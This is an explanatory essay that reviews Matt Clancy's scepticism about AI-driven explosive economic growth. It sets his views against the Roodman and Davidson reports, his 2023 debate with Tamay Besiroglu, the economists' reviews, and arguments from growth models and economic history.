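# Matt Clancy's Scepticism about AI-Driven Explosive Economic Growth

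## Explosive growth and the Open Philanthropy reports that took it seriously

Matt Clancy is an economist who studies where new ideas come from and how policy can produce more of them. He writes *New Things Under the Sun*, a "living literature review" of academic research on science and invention. In November 2022 he joined the funder Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), as the first head of its innovation policy programme. Since March 2025 he has led its Abundance and Growth Fund, which Coefficient Giving says has $120 million to spend on faster technological progress, economic growth and a lower cost of living. His staff profile, Coefficient Giving's *Matt Clancy*, lists earlier posts at the US Department of Agriculture, the Institute for Progress and Iowa State University, where he took his doctorate.

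Clancy expects advanced AI to speed up economic growth but doubts that growth will become explosive. He puts the chance at 10 to 20%, even if we reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that does most or all of the tasks people now do. Before he joined Open Philanthropy, it had published two long reports, by David Roodman in 2020 and Tom Davidson in 2021, that treated explosive growth this century as a real possibility. The argument he disputes comes largely from these reports.

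### What counts as explosive

*The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate between Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu, defines explosive growth as growth of at least ten times the annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Output per person grew by roughly 2% a year over the twentieth century, so the threshold is about 20% a year.

Ten years of 20% annual growth multiplies income by about 6.2. At 2%, the same gain takes 92 years. Clancy rounds this to 90 and points out that people once went from covered wagons to rockets in that time. Explosive growth would fit that much change into ten years, and the definition also covers growth that is faster or lasts longer.

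Davidson set his threshold at 30% a year. He also meant a tenfold increase, but in the growth of total world output, which is about 3% a year because it includes population growth and poorer countries catching up. A decade of 30% growth multiplies output almost fourteenfold, which would take 89 years at 3%. The two thresholds therefore describe a similar break with the past, though 30% is much harder to reach.

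### The semi-endogenous growth model

The case for taking such numbers seriously starts with the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Everyone can use the chain rule in calculus at the same time, whereas a firm that occupies a building keeps other firms out. Economists call goods like ideas non-rival, and Paul Romer won a Nobel prize for working out what they imply for growth.

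If a country builds a copy of every factory and staffs the copies with a second set of workers, output doubles without any new inventions, because the new factories use the existing designs. If the stock of ideas doubles too, output more than doubles. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) shows how reinvesting that output can make growth accelerate. In its example, four inputs (labour, capital, skills and technology) start at one unit each and together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, the economy reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 units. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so it adds 4 units to each input, raising each from 2 to 6. With every input tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36 units.

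Real economies have not behaved like this for the past century, and the semi-endogenous growth model explains why. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, sets out a version by the economist Charles Jones. Write *A* for the stock of ideas, *R* for the number of researchers and *L* for the number of workers in production, with land fixed. Then:

- output is proportional to A^σ × L^β
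- the flow of new ideas is proportional to A^φ × R^λ

The exponent φ is below 1. Dividing the flow of new ideas by the stock gives the growth rate of ideas, which is proportional to R^λ / A^(1−φ). As *A* rises the denominator rises with it, so a fixed number of researchers delivers slower and slower growth. This is the sense in which ideas get harder to find. To hold the growth rate steady the numerator has to keep pace, and it does so only if

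growth of ideas = λ × growth of researchers / (1 − φ).

With λ at 1 and φ at −2, for instance, the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year to keep ideas growing by 1%. In the long run, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population, so population growth limits how fast ideas can grow. The name includes "semi" because technology is produced inside the model, but its long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model.

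On this account, population depended on output for most of history. More ideas meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Davidson dates the end of that loop to about 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer rather than more numerous, and growth at the technological frontier settled near 2%. Besiroglu adds that biology limits human population growth to a few per cent a year, whatever parents want.

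AI that replaces workers would lift the limit on growth. Davidson imagines robots that can do any job for less than a person costs. Society could then spend output on labour, as it does on machines, and the added workers and researchers would raise output further. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, but the number of researchers would grow fast enough to compensate. If land or some other fixed input still matters, growth accelerates only if β + σλ/(1−φ) is greater than 1. The first term measures how much extra workers add directly, and the second how much they add through the ideas they find. Davidson judges that realistic values meet conditions like this.

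The argument depends heavily on the word "replaces". In many of the models Davidson surveys, the crucial condition for explosive growth is an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Below 1, whatever stays scarce becomes a bottleneck, and adding more of everything else helps less and less.

### Roodman's curve to infinity

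Roodman's report came first and has little to do with AI until its last pages. He wanted to know what would happen if the long-run pattern of economic history continued. His data are estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The first figure is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people times $400, an estimate of bare subsistence, and the last is $73.6 trillion.

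Constant growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but these data bend sharply upwards. They fit a curve in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and such a curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Davidson finds that each past doubling of world output raised the growth rate by about 40% on average. At that pace, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half times the length of the first.

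Roodman hoped that adding randomness might soften the conclusion. He used the mathematics that finance applies to share prices to build a model in which random shocks raise or lower output growth at every moment, so each run yields a different history. In one run the take-off comes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has still not come by 5000 CE. He ran 10,000 histories from the starting point of the data, and actual output stayed mainly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance of no explosion was negligible.

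The model fits the modern period worst. When Roodman used only the data up to 1700, output in 1820 came out at the 95th percentile of the model's projections, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The industrial revolution was a bigger jump than the earlier pattern suggested. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than projected. Davidson makes the same criticism more sharply, noting that the model's median growth rate for 2019 was 7.1%, about twice the actual rate. At 7.1%, output doubles in about ten years, and counting three and a half doubling times from 2019 puts infinite output around the middle of this century. Output actually took 19 years to double before 2019, which by the same rough arithmetic moves the date to the 2080s. Davidson built an alternative model that starts from actual recent growth, and in it explosive growth arrived about 40 years later.

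Roodman did not forecast an infinite economy, because he thinks a model that produces an infinity has left the range in which it works. He recalls that in 1960 a group led by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable and could lead to either explosion or collapse. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, his simulated explosion immediately turned into a collapse. If the long-run pattern continues, he thinks some kind of economic explosion will follow, with AI as the most plausible route.

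### Davidson's report

Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated in a draft that AI capable of driving world growth to 20 or 30% a year had about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. Open Philanthropy was using such estimates to choose between causes, and Davidson asked whether economics gave strong grounds for rejecting them. He concluded that it did not.

He sees conflicting evidence in two historical records. Income per person at the frontier has grown steadily for 150 years, while growth in world output has accelerated over ten thousand years. The semi-endogenous model accounts for both, and it implies that growth will slow this century as population growth does, unless AI restores the old feedback loop. For people who trust no model, he adds that growth has sped up before for reasons nobody fully understands, so nobody can rule out that it will do so again.

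Davidson discusses the objections at length and finds some partly convincing. In the best survey he could find, every economist gave at least a 90% chance that growth per person would average under 5% a year to 2100, though the survey did not ask about AI. The economist William Nordhaus had devised seven tests for whether US data showed signs of an approaching take-off. Five came out negative, and the trends in the other two were so slow that a simple extrapolation put the take-off around 2100. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his odds of explosive growth before 2040, but not his odds for later years. He also lists things that could hold growth down even with very capable AI: regulation, the mining and transport of materials, the time experiments take, and essential tasks that remain unautomated. He replies that the rewards for removing such obstacles would be huge, and that a single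 country willing to remove them might be enough.

In his main text, he puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. In an appendix, he gives about 30% for explosive growth that begins before 2100 and lasts more than ten years. He puts 45% on AI able to do any remote job as well as a top human worker by 2080. Given such AI, he puts 80% on a strong tendency towards explosive growth and 25% on an unforeseen bottleneck preventing it. Multiplying 80% by the 75% chance of no such bottleneck gives 60%, and multiplying that by 45% gives 27%. A small allowance for routes other than AI brings the total close to 30%. He writes that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He thought a slowdown more likely than an explosion, at about 40%.

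Progress in AI since 2021 is evidence about the 45%, but much weaker evidence about the 25% for bottlenecks, a subject Davidson says he had researched very little.

### What the economists said

Open Philanthropy published reviews alongside the report. The most detailed objections came from Benjamin Jones and mainly concerned bottlenecks. Jones, who co-wrote a model of AI and innovation that Clancy would use in 2023, praised the report but thought 30% growth very unlikely.

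Davidson had reasoned that if growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it might do so again. Jones distrusted this argument because the ratio depends entirely on a guess about ancient growth. The increase is a hundredfold if growth started at 0.03%, and infinite if it started at zero. The record does firmly show that growth once rose by about three percentage points. Jones also noted that with 30% annual growth, incomes would be about 1,000 times higher after 25 years (exact compounding gives about 700). To get there, societies would have to scrap and rebuild most of their equipment every few years, against the resistance of everyone who owned the old equipment or had trained to use it.

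He used maize to illustrate bottlenecks. In 2018 one Illinois farmer with one combine harvester harvested 3.5 million pounds of it in twelve hours. The effect on the economy is small, because maize became cheap and agriculture shrank from half of American output to a couple of per cent. Activities that an economy does well tend to shrink as a share of output until the ones it does badly dominate. Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%.

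Davidson replied that with a standard elasticity of two thirds, the same assumption makes output four times as large. The two calculations can both be right, since Jones's 50% corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37 in Davidson's formula. Their disagreement is therefore about how well plentiful work can substitute for scarce work. But even a fourfold rise over ten years is growth of 15% a year, which is below either threshold. Davidson's case therefore requires the AI systems to go on to automate the remaining half, and he argued that they would, through research and robotics. By the end of the exchange, Jones allowed that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. Davidson's appendix requires the growth to last about a decade.

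Dietrich Vollrath, another reviewer, focused on demand. He gave explosive growth in productivity perhaps a 20% chance and explosive growth in output almost none. He argued that people who grow rich that fast may choose to work much less, and that they will spend their money on the things machines improve least, because they want only so many goods like refrigerators. Davidson replied that average world income is about a sixth of the American level, which leaves room for a great deal of growth before people have all they want. Vollrath accepted that this could delay the effect he described, perhaps for a long time.

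In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of an earlier draft, Anton Korinek asked what is supposed to grow. National accounts measure what people consume and invest, so they would count much of what AI systems used for themselves as intermediate goods and exclude it from the total. The systems' energy use could also raise the cost of living for humans. One of his central scenarios was an AI take-off during which measured human output more or less stagnates. If he is right, a forecast about output could turn out wrong even as the change that worried Open Philanthropy happened.

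### Comparing the forecasts

| Author | Threshold | Time limit | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Output becomes infinite | None; median year 2047 | The fitted model holds | Near certain within the model; no personal forecast |
| Davidson | Over 30% a year for more than ten years | Begins before 2100 | None | About 30% |
| Davidson | The same | The same | AI able to replace workers arrives in time | About 60% |
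| Besiroglu | Ten times the past century's rate (about 20% a year) for at least ten years | None stated | AGI | 65% |
| Clancy | The same as Besiroglu | None stated | AGI | 10 to 20% |

Clancy's 10 to 20% and Davidson's 30% are further apart than they look, because Clancy's figure assumes that AI of the required kind has arrived, while Davidson's already includes the chance that it does not arrive in time. To turn Clancy's number into a forecast for the century, we have to multiply it by a probability of AGI. Besiroglu puts the probability of AI of this kind by 2100 at about 80%, which lowers Clancy's range to between 8 and 16%.

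Clancy's estimate is best compared with Davidson's 60%, though even this understates their disagreement, since Davidson's figure was for 30% growth and Clancy's for only 20%. Davidson's own calculation suggests where they may differ. If his 80% for the underlying tendency is unchanged, the chance of a bottleneck has to rise from 25% to between 75% and 88% before the result falls within Clancy's range.

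## The 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

*Asterisk* magazine published the debate in June 2023. Clancy told readers in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that he and Besiroglu had written it over several months in a shared document. Besiroglu was then a research scientist at MIT and the associate director of Epoch AI, a research institute he had helped to found. He put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if AGI were developed. Clancy put it at 10 to 20%, "depending on how I'm feeling", with most of that probability on growth close to 20% a year rather than far above it.

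Besiroglu first pointed out that growth had sped up before, and that parts of Asia had grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer countries. Clancy asked why AI should differ from electricity or computers, which had not accelerated growth. Besiroglu answered with the semi-endogenous model, in which AI workers restart the old feedback loop. Clancy agreed that the models imply this, and that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can produce ideas. But he thought the loop would restart only if AI could do everything, or if it took over work much faster than earlier machines had.

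### A model in which nobody can skip a task

Clancy took his argument from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose that inventing things requires every one of a huge number of tasks, from devising theories and running experiments to working out how to manufacture the result. Suppose also that innovation gets harder, so each task needs 1% more hours every year to keep the economy growing at 2%.

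If machines take over half the tasks, invention speeds up only if the displaced workers retrain for the other half. Each remaining task then has twice the staff and takes half the time. If the workers don't retrain, those tasks take as long as before, and invention goes no faster. When machines take over 1% of the tasks every year, the workers they free add about 1% to the staff of each remaining task, which exactly offsets the extra difficulty. Growth therefore stays at 2%, regardless of how much of the work machines already do.

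This holds only if the 1% is 1% of the tasks people still do. *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy's earlier article on the model, makes this clear. In that article, the number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year, and machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year. The number of inventors available for each remaining task therefore grows by 3% a year and doubles every 23 years. Each step up in technology needs twice the work of the last, so a step takes 23 years, compared with a century if people do everything themselves. After 100 years people do only a tenth of the original tasks, and a step still takes 23 years.

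The result changes completely if machines do all the tasks, because the economy can then build more inventors. In Clancy's example, each step allows ten times as many robots while the work required only doubles, so each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. If the first step takes a century, the next three take twenty years, four years and less than one year.

Aghion and colleagues derive the steady case by adding a term to the formula for the growth of ideas in the semi-endogenous model. With λ at 1, it becomes

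growth of ideas = (growth of researchers + θ / (1 − ε)) / (1 − φ)

where θ is the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year and ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Clancy's numbers fit this formula. He has no growth in researchers, no substitution (ε = 0) and a θ of 1%. Since 2% growth makes each task 1% harder, 1 − φ is one half, and the formula gives 2%. To reach 20% by this route, machines would have to take over 10% of the remaining tasks every year instead of 1%.

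Clancy considers the most critical assumption to be that every task is necessary. For example, machines might be able to analyse data while only people can run experiments. If more analysis could make up for fewer experiments, growth could still accelerate as if machines did everything. Clancy doubts that such substitution is possible for a large part of the work of innovation.

### How much partial automation can deliver

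Besiroglu accepted that bottlenecks exist but thought Clancy had exaggerated their effect. If AI can do 75% of all tasks, extra digital workers are worth less than extra people, and it might take ten times as many of them to match a doubling of all human labour. But digital workers are computations on chips, and he expected their number to grow by at least that much. Once people had also moved to the remaining tasks, he thought output could rise tenfold to a hundredfold, even if AI never learned to do the last 25%.

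A simple example shows where such figures come from. The calculation is this report's own, using a formula from *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a longer review of the arguments by Besiroglu and his Epoch colleague Ege Erdil. In the example, all tasks have equal weight. Machines supply unlimited amounts of 75% of them, and all the workers move to the other 25%, so each remaining task has four times as many workers. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, output rises fourfold. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, plentiful machine work partly makes up for scarce human work, and output rises 16-fold.

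| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output | Annual growth if it takes 15 years | Annual growth if it takes 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | 10% | 1.4% |
| 1/3 | 8 times | 15% | 2.1% |
| 1/2 | 16 times | 20% | 2.8% |
| 2/3 | 64 times | 32% | 4.2% |

Explosive growth requires output to rise more than sixfold in a decade. Without any substitution, automating three quarters of the economy cannot produce explosive growth on its own, however quickly it happens. With an elasticity of one half, the same automation raises output 16-fold, which is explosive growth only if it takes about 15 years or less. Over a century, a 16-fold rise is growth of under 3% a year, which would look ordinary.

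The speed of automation is therefore central to the dispute. Besiroglu argued that Clancy would be right only if automation took about a century, but he expected most of it to happen over a few decades around the middle of the 21st century.

Clancy replied that people have been automating work for a long time. Machines now unload ships, assemble cars and do the sums that rooms full of human "computers" once did. The workers they replaced moved to other jobs, rising wages made further automation more profitable, and spending on research went up, but growth did not accelerate.

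Besiroglu thought earlier automation had been slow because each machine took over a small part of production, required costly changes to the rest, and depended on the ingenuity of engineers, who are scarce. He thought an AI able to do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once, and that improving it depends largely on computing power, which money can buy. He said the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade, a 100-million-fold increase (doubling at that pace gives only about a million-fold). Clancy said the increase had not yet sped up the economy.

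Clancy and Besiroglu also made different assumptions about the last stage of automation. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, machines take over a fixed number of tasks each year, equal to 1% of the tasks people could do in 2020. If tasks cannot substitute for one another, cutting the number left to people from 100 to 99 raises output by 1%, from ten to nine raises it by 11%, and from two to one doubles it. Strong bottlenecks therefore delay explosive growth but make it more abrupt when it comes. Clancy instead assumes that machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so they never reach the last one. He suspects that the last few per cent will prove more important and more difficult than anyone expected. Theory cannot settle which assumption fits AI, though Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since calibrated a model with complementary tasks to the history of American automation.

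### "A billion little bottlenecks"

Besiroglu asked why Clancy was so confident that automation would be neither fast nor complete. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". He listed many of them and warned that he had probably missed many others that only people inside an industry would know about.

Clancy began by arguing that most jobs involve some physical work and that good robots may not arrive on time. Even if they do, he said, production may run short of materials such as rare earth metals. Besiroglu had already argued that whatever stays scarce becomes expensive, so investors will pay to automate it. He said a shortage of a material could hold back the whole economy only if the material was vital, had no substitute even with advanced technology, and was so scarce that a huge effort could not raise its supply about tenfold. He did not know whether rare earths met these conditions,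 and nobody had shown him that they did.

Data could be another limit. Much of what workers know has never been written down, and a robot may have to learn a job at the pace of a human apprentice because it cannot gain experience any faster. Besiroglu's closest reply was that models trained with enough computing power do many tasks well straight away. This seems incomplete, since more computing power does not supply the missing records.

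They spent longer discussing time as a constraint. Crops take a season to grow, diseases take years to progress, and engineers have to build and launch a rocket to learn why it fails. Besiroglu imagined a world with a thousand times more thinking devoted to research. Engineers could launch tens or hundreds of designs at once instead of one a year. That would waste a lot of rockets, but a much richer economy could afford it. Researchers could also design more informative experiments and replace some of them with simulations, for example of cars, chips or the toxicity of drugs. Besiroglu had no reply to Clancy's point that people have only so many hours a day to watch films or play games.

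Besiroglu felt least sure about regulation. Clancy's examples were drug trials, planning permission, clearance for autonomous aircraft and the licences that lawyers, plumbers and many others need. He expected governments to update these rules eventually, at the speed of democratic politics. Besiroglu answered that the potential gains would give people enormous incentives to remove the rules or get round them. The cost of training a given model was falling by about 60% a year, so hobbyists could afford the largest training runs of the time within ten years. Enforcing a ban would then require unprecedented surveillance. He also feared that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to shape the rules themselves.

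Besiroglu did not answer Clancy's last two examples in the debate. The first is that people pay to see live concerts even though they can hear the best recordings at home, many prefer to be taught in person, and they may insist on human judges and politicians. The second is that some work is a zero-sum competition. If rival advertisers, political parties or companies in a patent dispute all have brilliant AI, their efforts may largely cancel out.

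### Why Clancy was not persuaded

Clancy argued that these obstacles would prevent explosive growth in combination, though he did not think any one of them would do so alone. Materials would hold back some sectors, and time, data or regulation would hold back others. Some sectors would face no serious obstacle and might make explosive progress. But unless people wanted vastly more of what those sectors produce, their products would become cheap and shrink to a small share of GDP.

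A simulation by Aghion and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. Machines end up doing nearly every task, but automated goods settle at only about a third of GDP because their prices keep falling as machines produce more of them. People earn the other two thirds from a shrinking set of essential tasks.

Clancy also found Besiroglu's replies speculative. Parallel experiments, simulations and political reform might all work, but with so many unknowns, he suspected that most possible outcomes fall short of explosive growth. The reply on regulation seemed partly circular to him, because Besiroglu assumed an AI powerful enough to transform politics. If data or experiments seriously limited AI, it would not be that powerful, and regulations would be easier to keep in place.

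Clancy's objections rested on a distrust of the models themselves. Economists leave out of a model whatever makes little difference to what it is meant to explain. The further they take the model from past experience, the more likely an omission is to matter. Clancy was willing to conclude from growth models that advanced AI would speed up growth, but not by how much. He connected this with his doubts about AI. If reasoning could reliably forecast a world so unlike our own, machines with far more reasoning ability could remake the world. He suspected that intelligence is "too weak a light" for either task.

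This is a good argument against confidence in explosive growth, but it less clearly supports a figure as low as 10 to 20%, since a model that is unreliable far from past experience could be wrong in either direction. To justify the low figure, Clancy has to rely on the long record of steady growth and on his list of obstacles. Besiroglu concluded that extreme confidence either way was a mistake and that reasonable estimates lay between 25 and 75%, which puts Clancy's estimate just below the range. Clancy proposed that they meet again when GDP per person had tripled, which would take six years at 20% growth and 55 years at 2%.

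### Erdil and Besiroglu's fuller reply

Erdil and Besiroglu go through three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. They count growth as explosive if world output exceeds its previous peak by 30% in a single year. This rate is higher than the one used in the debate, but it does not have to last for a decade.

Two of their arguments for explosive growth assume AI that can replace workers generally. One is the semi-endogenous feedback loop. They use a well-known estimate for the American economy, which puts the contribution of new ideas at about 0.32 in the condition for accelerating growth, so the loop works as long as the returns to labour and capital together exceed 0.68. Most estimates put these returns close to 1.

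The other argument doesn't depend on new ideas. They estimate that hardware able to match the computation of a human brain costs about $15,000 per worker. If software could use that hardware as well as the brain uses its own computation, an economy that saved a fifth of its income could add AI workers and capital fast enough to grow by 30% a year. But if the brain does ten times more computation, as some estimates suggest, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used, though those prices were halving every two and a half years.

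Their third argument is the effect of partial automation in the worked example, and they trust it least. Nobody knows what share of tasks would remain, and the supply of machine work is not unlimited. They calculated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate none of the nine objections as likely to prevent explosive growth. They think regulation, slow automation, scarce inputs and the difficulty of making AI reliable are each "unlikely" to do so, and a preference for human service "very unlikely". They calculate that output could still rise a thousandfold or more even if people insisted on human labour for 5 to 10% of tasks. This result assumes an elasticity of 0.7 and depends heavily on it. With 25% of tasks left to people and an elasticity of one third, output rises only eightfold. They say in one place that this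 rise could still produce explosive growth if it happened within a decade, and in another that those two values could plausibly block explosive growth.

The review also bears on Clancy's claim that obstacles accumulate. Suppose each of nine objections had a 10% chance of preventing explosive growth. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 61%, but only 10% if they all succeeded or failed together. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are strongly linked, because they all depend on how much a large amount of intelligence can achieve. If AI is good at getting round one bottleneck, it is probably good at getting round others. This answers only part of Clancy's case, because he expected different obstacles to slow different sectors. Together, these could hold back growth even if none was decisive alone. The link also supports his view if intelligence turns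 out to be as weak a tool as he suspects.

They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives, and that a probability below 20% is unreasonably low. Nearly all of Clancy's range falls below that threshold.

### Besiroglu's position in 2025

In 2025 Besiroglu still expected explosive growth, but he was paying more attention to bottlenecks. That March, Epoch AI published *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation that accounts for limits on substitution and for the cost of expanding factories and computing capacity quickly. Users can choose whether displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce permanently. The model omits many of Clancy's obstacles, because it assumes a planner who directs investment for the good of consumers, and it has no separate limit for scarce data.

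By April Besiroglu and Erdil had left Epoch to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, which gives Besiroglu a commercial interest in the question. They told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that full automation of remote work was far off, with Erdil guessing about 2045 and Besiroglu somewhat earlier. Besiroglu also doubted that AI could set off an explosion by improving its own software alone, since research needs computing power and experiments as well as thought. His reasoning is close to Clancy's but addresses a narrower question.

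He told Patel that he agreed with economists about bottlenecks but wanted them to specify which tasks would remain and to give numbers for those tasks' share of output and how poorly other work could substitute for them. He based his own estimate on the Nvidia H100, a chip that performs roughly as much computation as the brain and cost about $30,000. If it ran software as good as the brain's, it could earn an American wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within a year, so the economy might double about once a year.

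He repeated the argument in a talk at Stanford that October. According to almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, he cited a survey in which leading growth economists expected growth of about 2% a year over the coming century, most with a 90% range of 1 to 4%. Compared with them, Clancy is unusually open to explosive growth, although his figure assumes AGI and theirs apparently did not.

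The chip calculation holds the wage at today's level. That is reasonable for the first AI worker, but less so for the billionth if some necessary tasks still require people. The work that AI can do would then become cheap, as maize did, and each new chip would take longer to pay for itself. How much longer depends on the numbers Besiroglu asked economists for, which Clancy did not try to supply in the debate.

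## Clancy's evidence from economic history, and what would change his mind

In the 2023 debate Clancy relied mainly on a model and a list of obstacles. When he discussed explosive growth again in a May 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he drew much more on history. He still put its probability at 10 to 20%. He told the host, Luisa Rodriguez, that even 5% growth a year would amaze him, but that he was far more sceptical of 20%.

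### Cheap computing and steady growth

Clancy told Rodriguez that an economy might speed up invention by automating all tasks, or most of them at once. It might also use machines so heavily for the tasks they do well that people could do the rest less thoroughly. He thinks the world has already tried this last approach. Chips improved so fast for so long that the computing power available for some tasks rose perhaps a millionfold or a billionfold, yet economic growth did not noticeably speed up. If abundant computing could replace other kinds of work, it should have done so by now. Clancy concludes that the tasks only people can do remain bottlenecks, however much computing power is available.

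The best reply is that computers used to do only a narrow range of tasks. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation, if the elasticity of substitution is one half and computers took over 10% of all tasks, in unlimited amounts, output would rise by 23%. Over fifty years that adds about 0.4% a year, which is easy to miss if ideas are getting harder to find at the same time. With the same elasticity, automating 75% of tasks raises output 16-fold. The history of computing is therefore compatible with both Besiroglu's forecast and Clancy's. But it is evidence against the assumption that machine work substitutes almost freely for human work. With an elasticity of 0.9, automating the same 10% would have nearly tripled output, and economists would have noticed an extra 2% a year.

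### Countries fifty years behind

Clancy's most original argument starts with a thought experiment in which AGI gives us 100 billion digital scientists, who hand over the blueprints for every technology we would otherwise have invented in the next fifty years. He asks whether the economy would then advance fifty years in a single year.

Many countries are already in this position, because the technology in wide use there is about fifty years behind America's. Clancy thinks their task is easier than ours would be. They can buy advanced chips from factories that already exist, go straight to mobile phones without laying telephone lines, and borrow from abroad to pay for this. Most still do not catch up quickly. The best performers, such as the fast-growing Asian economies, grew about 10% a year, with perhaps 15% in an exceptional year. Countries occasionally grow by 20%, but Clancy says these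 are almost always small ones that have found a lot of natural resources.

He admitted that he would object less to a forecast of 10% growth a year, since growth that fast has happened before. But ten years at that rate would multiply income by only 2.6, while explosive growth requires a sixfold rise.

The comparison with catch-up growth is weakest on labour. A poor country can copy a factory's design, but it still has to find and train people to build and run the factory. In Davidson's and Besiroglu's argument, AI supplies the workers as well as the designs. Catch-up growth shows what happens when a country gains access to a stock of ideas, but the case for explosive growth also depends on the number of workers rising. On the other hand, a frontier economy could not buy the new machines ready-made from a richer country, and extra workers would not remove the problems of incentives and trust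 that Clancy blames for slow catch-up.

Rodriguez said she expected Davidson to answer that people and AI systems would prioritize removing the frictions. Clancy said he was unsure. His job was to fund improvements to scientific institutions, and he had found it hard to persuade people to fix problems that plainly mattered. He said that strong incentives to solve a problem do not mean that anyone will solve it soon.

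### What the early growth models missed

Economists have made a similar forecast before. In the models that Robert Solow and others developed in the 1950s, each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, so capital earns the most where it is scarcest. Poor countries should therefore attract investment and catch up fast.

If capital earns a third of all income and a poor country lacks only capital, then a poor country with a tenth of a rich country's output per worker should offer investors 100 times the return. Clancy imagines an economist of the time objecting that various frictions would get in the way. A colleague would have replied that such a large gap was bound to overwhelm them. The colleague would have been wrong, because only a few countries grew fast, and even they grew more slowly than some people now expect of an economy with AGI.

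Later economists found that poor countries also lacked skills and technology, so the returns to capital there were never as high as the simple model implied. Defenders of the AI forecasts can say that this was a mistake about one assumption, which their own models don't make. They can also point out that growth models have projected too little growth, as Roodman's curve did for the nineteenth century when he fitted it only to data up to 1700. Still, Clancy's example undermines a common argument in the debate, that a very large number in a model is a reason to ignore whatever the model leaves out.

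### Growth before 1800

People who expect explosive growth often cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Growth had averaged about 0.1% a year for several centuries, then rose tenfold to 1%. Over a longer period that Clancy looked up, it was 1.6%.

Clancy checked this against the estimates of Angus Maddison, an economist who compiled very long series of national income. Between about 1200 and 1600, growth reached the rates of the Industrial Revolution about a third of the time. Periods of about 30 years that averaged such rates were not unusual, but later declines cancelled the gains. On this reading, the Industrial Revolution made a familiar rate of growth permanent. Growth of 20% would be stranger, because modern economies do not repeatedly reach 20% and then fall back.

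British records support part of this account. Broadberry reports in *British Economic Growth and Development* that income per person grew by 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and by 0.48% from 1700 to 1870, which he calls "not particularly fast". He thinks Britain stood out because its economy seldom shrank.

However, growth could be this fast "a third of the time" by chance, because incomes in a farming economy rise and fall with the harvest. If growth averaged 0.1% and varied from year to year with a standard deviation of three percentage points, it would exceed 1.6% in about 31% of years. The 30-year runs are harder to explain by chance, since the same variation would produce one only about once in 300 such periods. Some may have had little to do with new technology, because they followed plagues that left each survivor with more land. The change after 1800 was in trend growth. Economics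 Observatory, a site on which economists answer questions for the public, describes trend growth above 0.25% a year as "rare or impossible" before industrialisation.

Others have doubted the precedent for different reasons. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* contrasts steady acceleration with a history of separate "growth modes", one before farming, one after it and one since the Industrial Revolution. If growth comes in modes, another jump is possible, but two earlier jumps are a poor guide to its size or date. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concludes that history gives less reason to expect an explosion than people might suppose, partly because the accelerating model probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

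These doubts weaken Roodman's extrapolation more than they weaken the semi-endogenous argument. Economists can derive from theory, without evidence from the Industrial Revolution, that growth accelerates when output can buy more researchers.

### Full automation in a rich society

Clancy finds it very plausible that machines will eventually do nearly all work, perhaps better than people. He still doubts that growth would then explode. If the remaining problems are hard, society will have had a long time to grow rich before machines solve them, and people in a rich society can care about things unrelated to survival. They may want to talk to someone they know to be sentient, or keep paying for live performances. They may also prefer a crowded island where their friends live to beautiful new ones built by machines.

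This argument works only if automation is slow. If machines could do everything within twenty years and growth stayed at 2% until then, people would be only about 50% richer than today, and most would still have plenty of ordinary things to buy. The argument is much stronger for the next century than for the next few decades.

### Adoption across the economy

Rodriguez asked Clancy what would make him think explosive growth more plausible. Clancy said that because his case rests on frictions, he would look for rapid adoption of AI in many different sectors, though he gave no threshold. Rapid adoption in one sector would not change his mind much, because he expected a few sectors to have little friction.

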